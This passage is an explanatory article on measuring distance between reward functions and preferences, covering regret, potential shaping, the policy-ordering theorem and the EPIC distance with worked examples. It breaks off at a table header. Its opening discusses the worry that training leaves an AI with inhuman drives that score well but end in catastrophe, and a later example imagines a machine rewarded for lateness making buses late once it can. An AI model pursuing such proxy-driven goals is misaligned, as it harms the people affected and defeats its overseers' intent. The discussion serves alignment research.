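# Measuring how far apart two sets of values are: distances between reward functions, preference rankings and policies

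## Reward functions, rankings and what a distance between them must do

A distance between two sets of values is a single number that measures how much two formal specifications of what is worth pursuing differ. Machine-learning researchers built most of the recent distances because they train systems on a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and want to know how close that rule is to the one they intended. Statisticians have older methods for comparing rankings.

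Such a figure might also help with the question of how alien an AI's values are, which people mostly argue about without measurements. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *An Alien Mind* that machine intelligence comes from a process so unlike the one behind human intelligence that nobody can assume it follows human principles by default, or extends them to new cases as a person would. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses a stronger worry, that training may leave an AI with a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn high scores during training but lead to catastrophe once the system is more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. He considers this argument central to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but thinks it is weaker than they do. He argues that a system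 that dependably refuses to go rogue could be safe even if its motives resemble no human's, although he grants that strange motives are harder to predict.

Neither writer offers a scale, and "alien" needs one because people also differ from one another. Suppose, using made-up figures, that two randomly chosen people typically lie 0.3 apart on some measure. A machine 0.35 from the average person would then hardly count as alien, but one at 0.9 might. A number would let somebody check the claim, but we would first need to decide what it should measure.

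*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that 79% neither define nor describe "values". Yet 90% treat values as measurable, and 82% use preferences as a stand-in. I would not rely heavily on the exact percentages.

The sample grew out of four much-cited papers, most of them about training models from human feedback, so preferences were likely to feature heavily. The annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, which is modestly better than chance (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.22). The broad picture is still believable, and Smart and colleagues use it to object that writing values as a quantity to maximise assumes they are individual, static and reducible to one scale. The objection applies to every distance of the kind discussed here, because any part of a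 person's values that doesn't fit the formal object is left out before the comparison begins.

### Rewards, returns and regret

Suppose Ana and Ben each live alone. Each evening, each person's kitchen is in one of two states, tidy or messy, and they choose one of two actions, to wash up or leave the dishes. If they wash up, the kitchen is tidy the next evening, and if they leave the dishes, it is messy. A reward function R(s, a, s') gives a number to each step from state s by action a to state s'. Ana's gives −2 to a step in which she washes up and −3 to a step that ends in a mess. Ben hates washing up and barely notices mess, so his numbers are −4 and −1.

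Evenings add up, and later ones usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: at γ = 0.9, tomorrow's reward counts for 0.9 of tonight's and the next evening's for 0.81. The return is the discounted sum over the whole history:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. "Always wash up" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin every evening". J(π) is the average return of a policy π. Always washing up earns Ana −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, never washing up earns her −30, and tossing the coin earns her −25. Under Ben's reward function, always washing up earns −40 and never washing up earns −10. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, so Ana's is to always wash up and Ben's is to never wash up. The states, actions, rewards and discount factor, together with the probabilities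 of moving between states and of starting in each, form a Markov decision process.

Regret is how much reward is lost under one set of values when behaviour is chosen to suit another. If Ana lives by Ben's policy, her reward is −30 instead of −20, a regret of 10. If Ben lives by Ana's, his regret is 30. This doesn't mean Ben suffers three times as much, since nothing ties a unit of his reward to a unit of hers. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides each loss by the difference in reward between the best and worst policies under the same reward function. Ana and Ben each lose that whole difference, so both regrets equal 1.

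Regret depends on the environment, so low regret in one environment doesn't show that two sets of values are close. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. A user prefers A to B and B to C, while an agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. If the agent can reach A, it goes there and the user loses nothing, even though the agent's preferences are wrong. If A is blocked, the same agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. Watching a trained system can also make a good reward function look bad, because the system may do badly only because its training failed. Comparing the reward functions directly avoids both problems.

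### Utility functions and bare rankings

A reward function scores each step, while a utility function gives each outcome a number so that a person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people choose as if maximising expected utility if their preferences meet four conditions. They must be able to compare any two gambles, and they must never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They must be indifferent between any middling gamble and some mixture of a better and a worse one. Finally, mixing the same third gamble into both options must never reverse their preference.

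We can assign utilities by asking a person about gambles. If Ana's best option for Sunday is a concert and her worst is a tax return, we can give these utilities of 1 and 0. We then ask her to choose between a walk for certain and a gamble that brings the concert with probability p and the tax return otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, the walk has utility 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, because with any other pair that gives the concert the higher number, the walk would still be seven-tenths of the way from the tax return to the concert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states that the utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that we can multiply it by any positive number and add any constant without changing the preferences it represents. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same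 way, since they measure the same temperatures with different zero points and degree sizes.

This freedom makes it harder to define a distance. The gambles that Ana and Ben take fix the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes on each person's own scale, but they don't show whether a 1 on her scale is as good as a 1 on his. Comparing the two scales requires a convention that the gambles don't provide.

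A preference ordering, or ranking, contains less information than a utility function. It shows that the concert is better than the walk and the walk better than the tax return, but not by how much. A person who gives the walk a utility of 0.99 has the same ranking as a person who gives it 0.01, though the first would hardly ever risk the walk for a chance of the concert and the second would accept almost any odds. A reward function determines the return of every history, those returns serve as utilities, and utilities determine a ranking. These steps can't be reversed; for example, a ranking of outcomes alone is compatible with infinitely many utility functions.

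### Why subtraction fails

The L2 distance, the usual way to measure how far apart two lists of numbers are, is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Skalse and colleagues reject it for reward functions because it can be large when two reward functions order all policies identically and tiny when they order them in opposite ways.

Ana's example shows both faults. Her reward function R is the pair (−2, −3), for washing up and for mess. Multiplying R by 100 gives (−200, −300), which leads to the same choice in every situation, but the L2 distance between R and 100R is about 357. Shrinking R to a thousandth of its size gives (−0.002, −0.003), and reversing the signs then gives (0.002, 0.003). These two small reward functions rank every pair of policies in opposite orders, except pairs that both rate equally, yet the distance between them is only about 0.007. The distance between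 εR and −εR approaches zero as ε does.

Dividing each pair by its own length first would stop the distance from depending on scale, but it would still depend on the zero point. Adding 100 to both of Ana's numbers gives (98, 97) and raises every policy's return by exactly 1,000, so her preferences don't change. Yet after the division, the old and new pairs are 1.99 apart, when exact opposites are 2 apart. A usable distance has to ignore both scale and zero point and, for reward functions, certain other changes that leave preferences untouched.

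### What to ask of a distance

A premetric is a function d(x, y) that is never negative and is zero when x = y. A pseudometric is a premetric that is also symmetric, so d(x, y) = d(y, x), and obeys the triangle inequality, so d(x, z) is never more than d(x, y) + d(y, z). A metric is a pseudometric in which only identical objects are at distance zero. Raw regret between Ana and Ben is 10 one way and 30 the other, so it is not symmetric and is at best a premetric.

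The last condition for a metric, that only identical functions can be at distance zero, is wrong for values. R and 100R are different functions, so any metric must put some distance between them, even though they rank every choice the same way. Gleave and colleagues therefore use a pseudometric, which allows zero distance between different functions such as these. Research on inferring reward functions from an agent's behaviour also supports this choice. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) stress that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A metric would separate all of them, even though the observations could not support those distinctions.

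The triangle inequality lets one compare other valuers with a substitute when questioning the true valuer takes too much time or money. If the substitute is within a known distance ε of the true valuer, each measured distance is off by at most ε. Symmetry is more of a convenience. The loss from one valuer to another can differ from the loss in the other direction, even after adjusting for scale, and a symmetric distance hides that difference.

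Gleave and colleagues want a pseudometric that ignores irrelevant changes. It should also take little compute to approximate, predict how similar the behavior of trained policies will be, and not change much with the coverage distribution, which is the weighting over steps used to compare the two functions. Skalse and colleagues set a stricter condition for a distance of zero, allowing it only between reward functions that order all policies identically. They also want a small distance to rule out a large loss, and a large distance to mean that a large loss is possible.

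These requirements are sensible for engineers checking a reward function before training on it. They do not include a comparison with the distances between people, which we would need to support a claim about alien values. A measure could meet all of them without making it obvious what a distance of 0.4 means.

### Four outcomes and three valuers

A small example makes the choice between measures easier to see. It is an invention for the purpose, and none of the papers contains it. Three valuers, P, Q and R, assign utilities to four outcomes (R is a valuer here, not a reward function):

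| Outcome | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| b | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| c | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 11 |

P and Q both rank d far below the other three outcomes, which they rank in opposite orders. P and R assign exactly the same values to a, b and c, but R ranks d highest. Choices between gambles show the same pattern. An agent maximizing P would swap b for a gamble with a 90% chance of a and a 10% chance of d, and an agent maximizing Q would accept the same gamble with c in place of a. An agent maximizing R would value b the same as a one-in-three chance of d, with c otherwise.

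If we measure distance by subtracting utilities, Q is about 2.8 from P and R is 11 from P. But multiplying Q's utilities by ten, which changes none of Q's preferences, increases its distance from P to about 141.

It might help to know what d is, but the table doesn't include that. If a, b and c are three good dinners, d could be a plate of liver, which P and Q hate and R loves, or it could be food poisoning. Going by the numbers alone, is P further from Q, who reverses the order of the three good outcomes, or from R, who disagrees only about d?

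## When two reward functions express the same preferences

Two changes besides rescaling alter the numbers in a reward function but not the preferences it expresses. They are harder to spot than rescaling because they can make a negative reward positive or attach the reward to a different event.

### Moving reward in time

Suppose Ana is at home and can either stay in, which earns 3, or go to a concert. The trip takes three steps. Going from home to the station earns −1, from the station to the city −1, and from the city into the concert hall 10. Either plan ends the evening. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the trip returns −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, which is more than 3, so she goes.

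Now give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s'. The potentials can be any numbers, except that a state where the process ends must have a potential of zero. With potentials of 2 at home, 5 at the station and 10 in the city, the rewards become:

| Step | Old reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to station | −1 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 1.5 |
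| Station to city | −1 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 | 3 |
| City to concert hall | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Staying in | 3 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 |

The trip now returns 1.5 + 2.7 + 0 = 4.2, and staying in returns 1. Both have fallen by 2, the potential of home, so the trip is still better by 3.2. The other potentials have dropped out. If s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the four states along the route, the discounted additions are:

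[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). On a route that never ends, discounting shrinks the leftover term for the latest state towards zero. This change is called potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that potential shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states.

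Anyone reading the new numbers would think that Ana likes trains and doesn't care about music. Other potentials give odder results. If we set each state's potential to the best return available from it (6.2 at home, 8 at the station and 10 in the city), all three steps of the trip earn 0, including the concert, and the only nonzero reward is −3.2 for staying in.

The shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor used to construct them. If Ana were more impatient, with γ at 0.5, the original rewards would total 1 for the trip and 3 for the evening in, so she would stay at home. The shaped rewards from the table would total 3 for the trip and 1 for the evening in, so she would go on the trip.

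Adding 100 to both of Ana's washing-up rewards, which left her preferences unchanged, is also potential shaping, with a potential of −1,000 in both states of the kitchen. This works only because the evenings go on for ever. When a process can end, adding a constant to every reward makes longer routes more or less attractive. If we subtract 10 from the reward for every step of Ana's night out, the trip returns −20.9 and staying in returns −7, so she no longer goes.

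### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

An agent rewarded only at its goal can take a long time to learn to reach it, so engineers add rewards for progress, but these can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 to address this problem. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates it with a bicycle on a line of positions, where each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100 and there is no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction raises the reward for a forward move to 2, while a backward move still has a reward of −1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it moves forward and back, so it can collect more reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

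Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a learning agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's example, a potential that rises by 3 per position prevents this, because moving back loses the 3 that moving forward gained. The total reward for the round trip is then −2, the same as with no bonus.

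Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping does not change which policies are optimal, whatever the environment. In the proof Klassen sets out, shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. It also lowers every policy's value in s by Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

They also proved the converse, that any other addition changes the best policy in some environment, for some original reward function. If the additions don't cancel, two routes from the same start can gain different amounts from them. We can then choose an original reward that slightly favours the route that gains less, so that the additions make the other route better.

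The theorem is about additions that preserve the best policy for every original reward function, so it doesn't rule out positive scaling. Adding a reward function R to itself is usually not potential shaping, yet it only doubles R and leaves its preferences unchanged. Adding R to a different reward function could change the best policy.

### Scaling and redistribution

Positive scaling, such as replacing R with 100R, is sure to preserve preferences only if it applies to the whole function. Multiplying just the two travel costs in Ana's original rewards by 4 cuts the trip's return from 6.2 to 0.5, so she stays at home.

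The remaining change alters the rewards for a step's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. A reward can depend on where a step ends, which the agent often doesn't control. Suppose that Ana's bus is on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2. One reward function gives 5 for arriving on time and −10 for arriving late. Another gives 0 for arriving on time and 10 for arriving late. Both average 2. Ana can choose whether to take the bus but not whether it is late, so both functions give every policy the same expected return.

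S'-redistribution changes rewards across possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each action in each state the same. It also allows any change to the reward for a step that can't happen. For example, adding a million points for taking the bus and arriving on the moon wouldn't affect any choice.

### The policy-ordering theorem

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function preserve the best policies and several other objects, but left the ordering of all policies to later research. They thought this ordering mattered because training often falls short of the best policy. Skalse and Abate then proved that two reward functions order all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state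 reachable.

Shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, scaling multiplies every return by the same positive number, and redistribution leaves every return unchanged, so none of them can change the order of the policies. Conversely, if two reward functions rank all policies the same way, some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

### What has to stay the same

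The size of the set of equivalent reward functions depends on which preferences we want to keep. Suppose Ana could also see a film, which earns 4 and ends the evening. Cutting the 4 to 1 leaves the concert as her best plan but puts the film below staying in. Because this changes the ordering, the three transformations cannot produce it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe all the changes that keep the best policies in one environment. We can assign any new value to each state, as long as the best actions achieve exactly that value and every other action falls short of it. How far the others fall short matters only if the best actions become unavailable, for example because the concert sells out.

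Scaling the rewards changes the behavior of an agent that chooses better actions more often but not always. In Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of such choices, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of a fixed constant times the action's long-run value. If the constant is 1 and one of two actions has a long-run value 1 higher than the other, the agent takes the better action about 73% of the time. Tripling the rewards raises this to about 95%. Potential shaping and S'-redistribution don't affect these frequencies.

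Two reward functions can rank every policy the same way and still express different preferences between gambles over whole histories. Someone who gains 5 from a punctual bus and loses 10 from a late one would prefer the history in which the bus is on time. Someone who gains nothing from a punctual bus and 10 from a late one would prefer the opposite. They agree about every policy only because no available policy lets them choose between those histories. S'-redistribution therefore doesn't preserve preferences between gambles with other odds. Potential shaping does, provided that every starting state has the same potential, since otherwise histories with different beginnings would lose different amounts of reward.

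| What has to stay the same | Potential shaping | Positive scaling | S'-redistribution | Anything else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policies in one environment | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Yes, such as reordering worse options |
| Ordering of all policies in one environment | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No |
| Choice frequencies of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | No |
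| Preferences between gambles over histories | Only with equal starting potentials | Allowed | Only for steps that cannot occur | No |

S'-redistribution also no longer guarantees the same preferences if the environment changes. If Ana's bus becomes late half the time, its average reward is −2.5 under the reward function that penalises lateness and 5 under the one that rewards it. If walking earns 1, walking is now better under the first function and the bus is better under the second, although the bus was better under both before.

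The gap can be as large as we like. Rewards of 70 for a punctual bus and −270 for a late one also average 2 at the old odds, but they average −100 at the new ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, S'-redistribution in the old one can produce any expected reward in the new one. This limits what we can infer about a reward function from behaviour in a single environment. The result requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If rewards can depend only on the current state and action, S'-redistribution cannot change them.

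Potential shaping and positive scaling still preserve the ordering in every environment if the discount factor stays the same. Requiring two reward functions to have the same best policy in every environment also removes much of the extra freedom in the table's first row, because in some environments the favourite option is missing and the agent has to choose among the rest.

### The geometry

With |S| states and |A| actions, we can treat a reward function as a list of |S| × |A| × |S| numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The list is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The changes that shaping and redistribution can make form a subspace, a flat region through zero, because adding two of them or multiplying one by any number gives another change of the same kind. Adding any of these changes to a reward function never affects the ordering of policies.

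Under redistribution, only the expected reward for each state and action matters, which leaves |S||A| numbers. Potential shaping removes another |S| dimensions, because each state has one free potential, leaving |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1). Positive scaling makes all points on the same ray from zero equivalent, so only a reward function's direction matters in the remaining space. The zero point represents complete indifference between policies.

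Ana and Ben's kitchen has two states and two actions. Its reward functions have eight entries, but only two dimensions affect preferences between policies, so we can draw every possible set of these preferences as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The first coordinate can be the gain from washing up tonight instead of leaving the dishes when the kitchen is tidy, and the second can be the same gain when it is messy, assuming in both cases that the person washes up every evening afterwards. Ana's arrow is then (1, 1) and Ben's is (−3, −3).

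Ana's and Ben's arrows point in exactly opposite directions, so they rank every pair of policies in opposite orders, apart from ties. Yet their rewards, (−2, −3) for Ana and (−4, −1) for Ben, make them look like two people who dislike the same chores to different degrees. Suppose a third person, Cleo, doesn't mind mess but loses 1 by washing up in a tidy kitchen and 4 in a messy one. Her arrow is (1.7, −1.3), which points in neither Ana's direction nor Ben's.

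The geometry also explains why, as the theorem states, no other changes to a reward function preserve its preferences. Skalse and Abate use the occupancy measure of a policy, which is the discounted frequency with which it takes each possible step. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that step and summing gives the policy's expected return. Policies with the same return therefore lie on a flat slice through the set of occupancy measures, and the slices for different returns are parallel. Two reward functions that rank all policies alike must have the same slices, with returns rising in the same direction, so they can differ only in scale, apart from shaping and redistribution.

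A single choice between the four outcomes a, b, c and d has 4 − 1 = 3 dimensions. Subtracting the reward for d from the rewards for a, b and c gives (10, 9, 8) for P, (8, 9, 10) for Q and (−1, −2, −3) for the valuer R. None of these is a positive multiple of another, so the three valuers have different preferences. This doesn't show whether Q or R is closer to P. A distance has to compare directions, and the angle between two directions depends on the coordinates and how much weight each one gets. EPIC, one of the first distances built for reward functions, handles potential shaping by choosing a standard representative for each set of functions that differ only in that way.

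### Judging a reward function by its appearance

With some potentials added, Ana's reward function rewards riding trains and gives nothing for reaching the concert. An engineer who found this function in a machine might think the machine's values were bizarre, although it expresses the same preferences as Ana's original. A strange-looking reward function is therefore not evidence of strange preferences until somebody has removed the effects of shaping, scaling and redistribution. Nor is a familiar-looking one evidence of familiar preferences, as the example of Ana and Ben shows.

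The late bus is a harder case. In the original environment, a machine that gets a reward of 10 for lateness and nothing for punctuality ranks every policy as an ordinary passenger would, so on that definition it has the same preferences. But if the machine learned how to delay the bus and its rewards stayed the same, it would have a reason to make everyone late, unlike the passenger. Two reward functions that are equivalent in one environment may therefore rank policies differently once an agent gains new abilities, because it then has more policies to choose from.

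## EPIC: comparing rewards without training a policy

Engineers usually test a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) is a distance between reward functions that can be computed without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and believed that nobody had quantified the difference between reward functions this way before.

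EPIC replaces each reward function with a canonical version, which is the same for all functions that differ only by potential shaping. It then measures how closely the two canonical versions correlate over a chosen set of steps. The resulting distance lies between 0 and 1, and neither shaping nor positive scaling affects it.

### Removing the shaping

Suppose somebody has shaped Ana's washing-up rewards, using a potential of 0 for a tidy kitchen, 10 for a messy one and a discount factor γ of 0.9. Leaving the dishes in a tidy kitchen now earns 6 and washing up in a messy one earns −12, so Ana appears to enjoy making a mess. EPIC removes the shaping with this formula:

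C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, and M is the average of m over all states. The average in m(s) uses chosen weights for the actions and states, with the action and next state drawn independently. It therefore includes steps that can't happen, and the reward function must assign rewards to them too. In Ana's original function, for example, washing up and still ending in a mess incurs both penalties, for a total of −5, while leaving the dishes and ending with a tidy kitchen earns 0. With equal weights, the shaped function has an m of 2 for the tidy kitchen and −8 for the messy one, so M is −3.

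| Step | Shaped reward | γm(s') | −m(s) | −γM | Canonical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, wash up, tidy | −2 | 1.8 | −2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Tidy, leave dishes, messy | 6 | −7.2 | −2 | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| Messy, wash up, tidy | −12 | 1.8 | 8 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Messy, leave dishes, messy | −4 | −7.2 | 8 | 2.7 | −0.5 |

Ana's original rewards, −2 for washing up and −3 for leaving the dishes, produce the same last column. For these rewards, m is −2.5 in both states, so the formula just adds 2.5 to every reward.

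This works because the effects of any change in potential cancel out. Adding 1 to the potential of the state where a step ends adds γ to the reward for the step, but it also takes 1 off the rewards for leaving that state, so γm(s') falls by γ. Adding 1 to the potential of the state where the step begins lowers both the reward and m(s) by 1, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The term −γM removes what remains from the averaging, along with any constant added to every reward. Afterwards, as Gleave and colleagues point out, the average reward for leaving any state is zero.

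The cancellation works for any weights, but spreading them widely limits the effect of a single wrong entry. If a learned reward function is off by 1 for one step, the correction can change by up to 0.36 in Ana's kitchen. With 100 equally weighted states and ten equally weighted actions, it changes by at most about 0.001.

### From correlation to distance

Canonical rewards still have a scale, so EPIC compares them by their Pearson correlation ρ, which ignores it. The correlation between two lists of numbers is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and −1 when the multiple is negative. It is 0 when there is no linear relation between them. The Pearson distance is:

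D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

*Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) explains that if each list has an average of zero, ρ is the cosine of the angle θ between them. D then equals sin(θ/2), which is half the straight-line distance between the tips of two arrows of length 1 separated by that angle.

| Correlation | Angle | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|
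| 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.98 | 11° | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 0.87 |
| −1 | 180° | 1 |

The square root makes the distance satisfy the triangle inequality. Some statisticians call plain 1 − ρ the "Pearson distance", and *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) proves that this version violates the inequality. For example, if three vectors point at 0°, 60° and 120°, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between two of them, then 1 − ρ is 0.5 between neighbours but 1.5 between the outer two, which is more than the two shorter distances combined. The version with the square root gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.87, which satisfies the inequality.

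Equivalent reward functions have an EPIC distance of 0 and only exact opposites reach 1, but uncorrelated ones are 0.71 apart rather than 0.5. In tests with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Gleave and colleagues got about 0.71 between rewards for running and rewards for doing backflips. A set of values unrelated to ours would likewise be about 0.71 away. Small distances can also be misleading, because a distance of 0.1 already requires a correlation of 0.98.

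### Which steps count

The correlation also depends on how the coverage distribution weights the steps. After canonicalisation with equal weights, Ana's rewards are 0.5 for washing up and −0.5 for leaving the dishes, and Ben's are −1.5 and 1.5. If the distribution gives equal weight to the steps that can happen and none to the rest, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1. This is correct, because Ana and Ben rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

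If we instead weight every combination of state, action and next state equally, the comparison includes impossible ones. Ana and Ben both score 2.5 for leaving the dishes and finding the kitchen tidy, and −2.5 for washing up and finding it messy. Their agreement on these impossible combinations raises the correlation to 0.74 and reduces the distance to 0.36.

Gleave and colleagues let impossible steps into the canonical reward because a step that can't happen in training might become possible later. They recommend a coverage distribution spread broadly over plausible steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's canonicalisation evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike any in their training data, where those rewards are inaccurate. Later distances take more account of how the environment works.

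### The four outcomes

In a one-off choice, the reward depends only on where the step ends. Then m is the same for every state, so γm(s') cancels γM and canonicalisation only subtracts the average reward. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the correlation, so EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between two lists of utilities. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar shortcut for rewards that depend only on the state.

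The three valuers from the first section can now have their distances. P's utilities for a, b, c and d are 10, 9, 8 and 0, with an average of 6.75, so their deviations from it are 3.25, 2.25, 1.25 and −6.75. Q's utilities are 8, 9, 10 and 0, and the deviations are 1.25, 2.25, 3.25 and −6.75. Multiplying the deviations pair by pair and adding gives 58.75, and the squared deviations add up to 62.75 for each valuer. With all four outcomes weighted equally:

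ρ(P, Q) = 58.75/62.75 = 0.94, so D = 0.18

R's utilities are 10, 9, 8 and 11, which deviate from their average by 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and 1.5. The squares add up to 5, and the products with P's deviations add up to −11.5:

ρ(P, R) = −11.5/√(62.75 × 5) = −0.65, so D = 0.91

Q and R are 0.97 apart. By this measure, P is close to Q, who ranks the three good outcomes in the opposite order to P. P is further from R than from somebody with unrelated values, although P and R assign the same utilities to three of the four outcomes.

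Outcome d is responsible because it supplies 73% of P's squared deviations, so the correlation depends mostly on agreement about d. That seems right to me if d is a catastrophe that could easily happen, but much less so if d is a dish that nobody is likely to serve. The figure of 0.91 depends on giving d a quarter of the weight, which nothing in the utilities justifies.

### What the regret bound guarantees

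Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward function. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for reward functions R_A and R_B, and J_A is the expected return under R_A, then:

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ × D(R_A, R_B)/(1 − γ)

The left side is the regret. On the right, ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of R_A's rewards, calculated as the square root of their average square over the coverage distribution. K must be large enough that, for every step, K times the step's coverage weight is at least the probability that either policy takes that step at any given time.

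The factor of 16 comes from multiplying the constants in three loose inequalities, 2 × 2 × 4. For either of the two best policies, the returns under the two reward functions differ by at most K/(1 − γ) times the average gap between the functions over the coverage distribution. Regret can be twice that, because the gap can overstate one policy's return and understate the other's. Once both functions are canonicalised and scaled to the same size, the average gap between them is at most twice the EPIC distance. Returning to the original rewards multiplies the bound by up to four, because canonicalisation can make a function up to four times larger.

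The possible regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor where a suitable K exists. Gleave and colleagues prove a version for continuous states and actions that requires the rewards to vary smoothly, because otherwise a reward could change sharply at isolated points that have no weight in the coverage distribution.

With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 8 for Ana's kitchen and ten million for an environment with 1,000 states and ten actions. Even in the kitchen the guarantee is useless. The typical size of Ana's rewards is 3.08, 1/(1 − γ) is 10 and her distance from Ben is 0.36, so with K at 8 the bound on her regret is about 1,420. Her actual regret from living by Ben's policy is 10, the largest that any policy could give her. The bound would rule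 out some possible regret only if the distance were below about 0.0025, which means a correlation above 0.99998.

A coverage distribution closer to what the two policies do would make K smaller, but finding those policies requires the training that EPIC is supposed to avoid. If the coverage distribution leaves out a step that either policy takes, no K is large enough, so there is no guarantee.

A large distance does not prove that regret will be high either. In an environment where actions make no difference to the return, regret is zero however far apart the reward functions are.

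### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues had no established alternatives to compare EPIC with, so they developed two. One, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), is the Pearson distance between the returns of a set of episodes under the two reward functions. ERC is easy to program, but potential shaping changes an episode's return by an amount that depends on its starting state. If episodes start in different states, shaping both functions with the same very large potential can push ERC towards 0, and shaping them with very large opposite potentials can push it towards 1.

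Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all the functions equivalent to one reward function for the one nearest to a second reward function. It then divides the distance between them by the corresponding distance for a reward of zero everywhere. Shaping and scaling do not change the exact result, but swapping the two reward functions can. In one two-state example, the result is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other. Outside small environments, NPEC relies on gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search that may stop before it finds the nearest function.

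Gleave and colleagues used EPIC to compare reward functions in a gridworld of nine squares. The reward function Dense is a rescaled, shaped version of Sparse. The two look quite different, but the EPIC distance between them is 0. Two others, Path and Cliff, are 0.27 apart even though they have the same best policy when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour along the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into squares with a penalty of 4. Somebody who only watched trained agents in a grid where moves never fail could wrongly conclude that Path and Cliff were equivalent.

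In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the middle. One reward function rewards it only for being near the middle, while an equivalent one adds a shaping term that rewards progress. The estimated EPIC distance between such pairs was below 0.001, but for one pair the NPEC distance was 0.58 and the ERC distance was 0.56.

EPIC was also quick. A rough version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. Training policies for the comparison took over four hours, and NPEC took over eight. ERC did better in one respect in Hopper, where it rated running and backflipping rewards as closer together if both favoured the same direction, while EPIC's distances did not reflect this similarity.

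### Learned rewards in a maze

The main experiment used PointMaze, in which a simulated point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions from synthetic data using four methods. Regression fitted a function to the true reward values, and preference comparison fitted one to judgements about which of two short stretches of behaviour was better. The other two methods were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations, one using only the state and the other using both the state and the action.

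They measured each function's distance from the true reward using coverage from random behaviour, from an expert policy, and from a mixture that switched between the two. They then trained new policies on each function, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored the policies by the true reward. Higher returns (closer to zero) are better. The distances in this table are multiplied by 1,000.

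| Reward function | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
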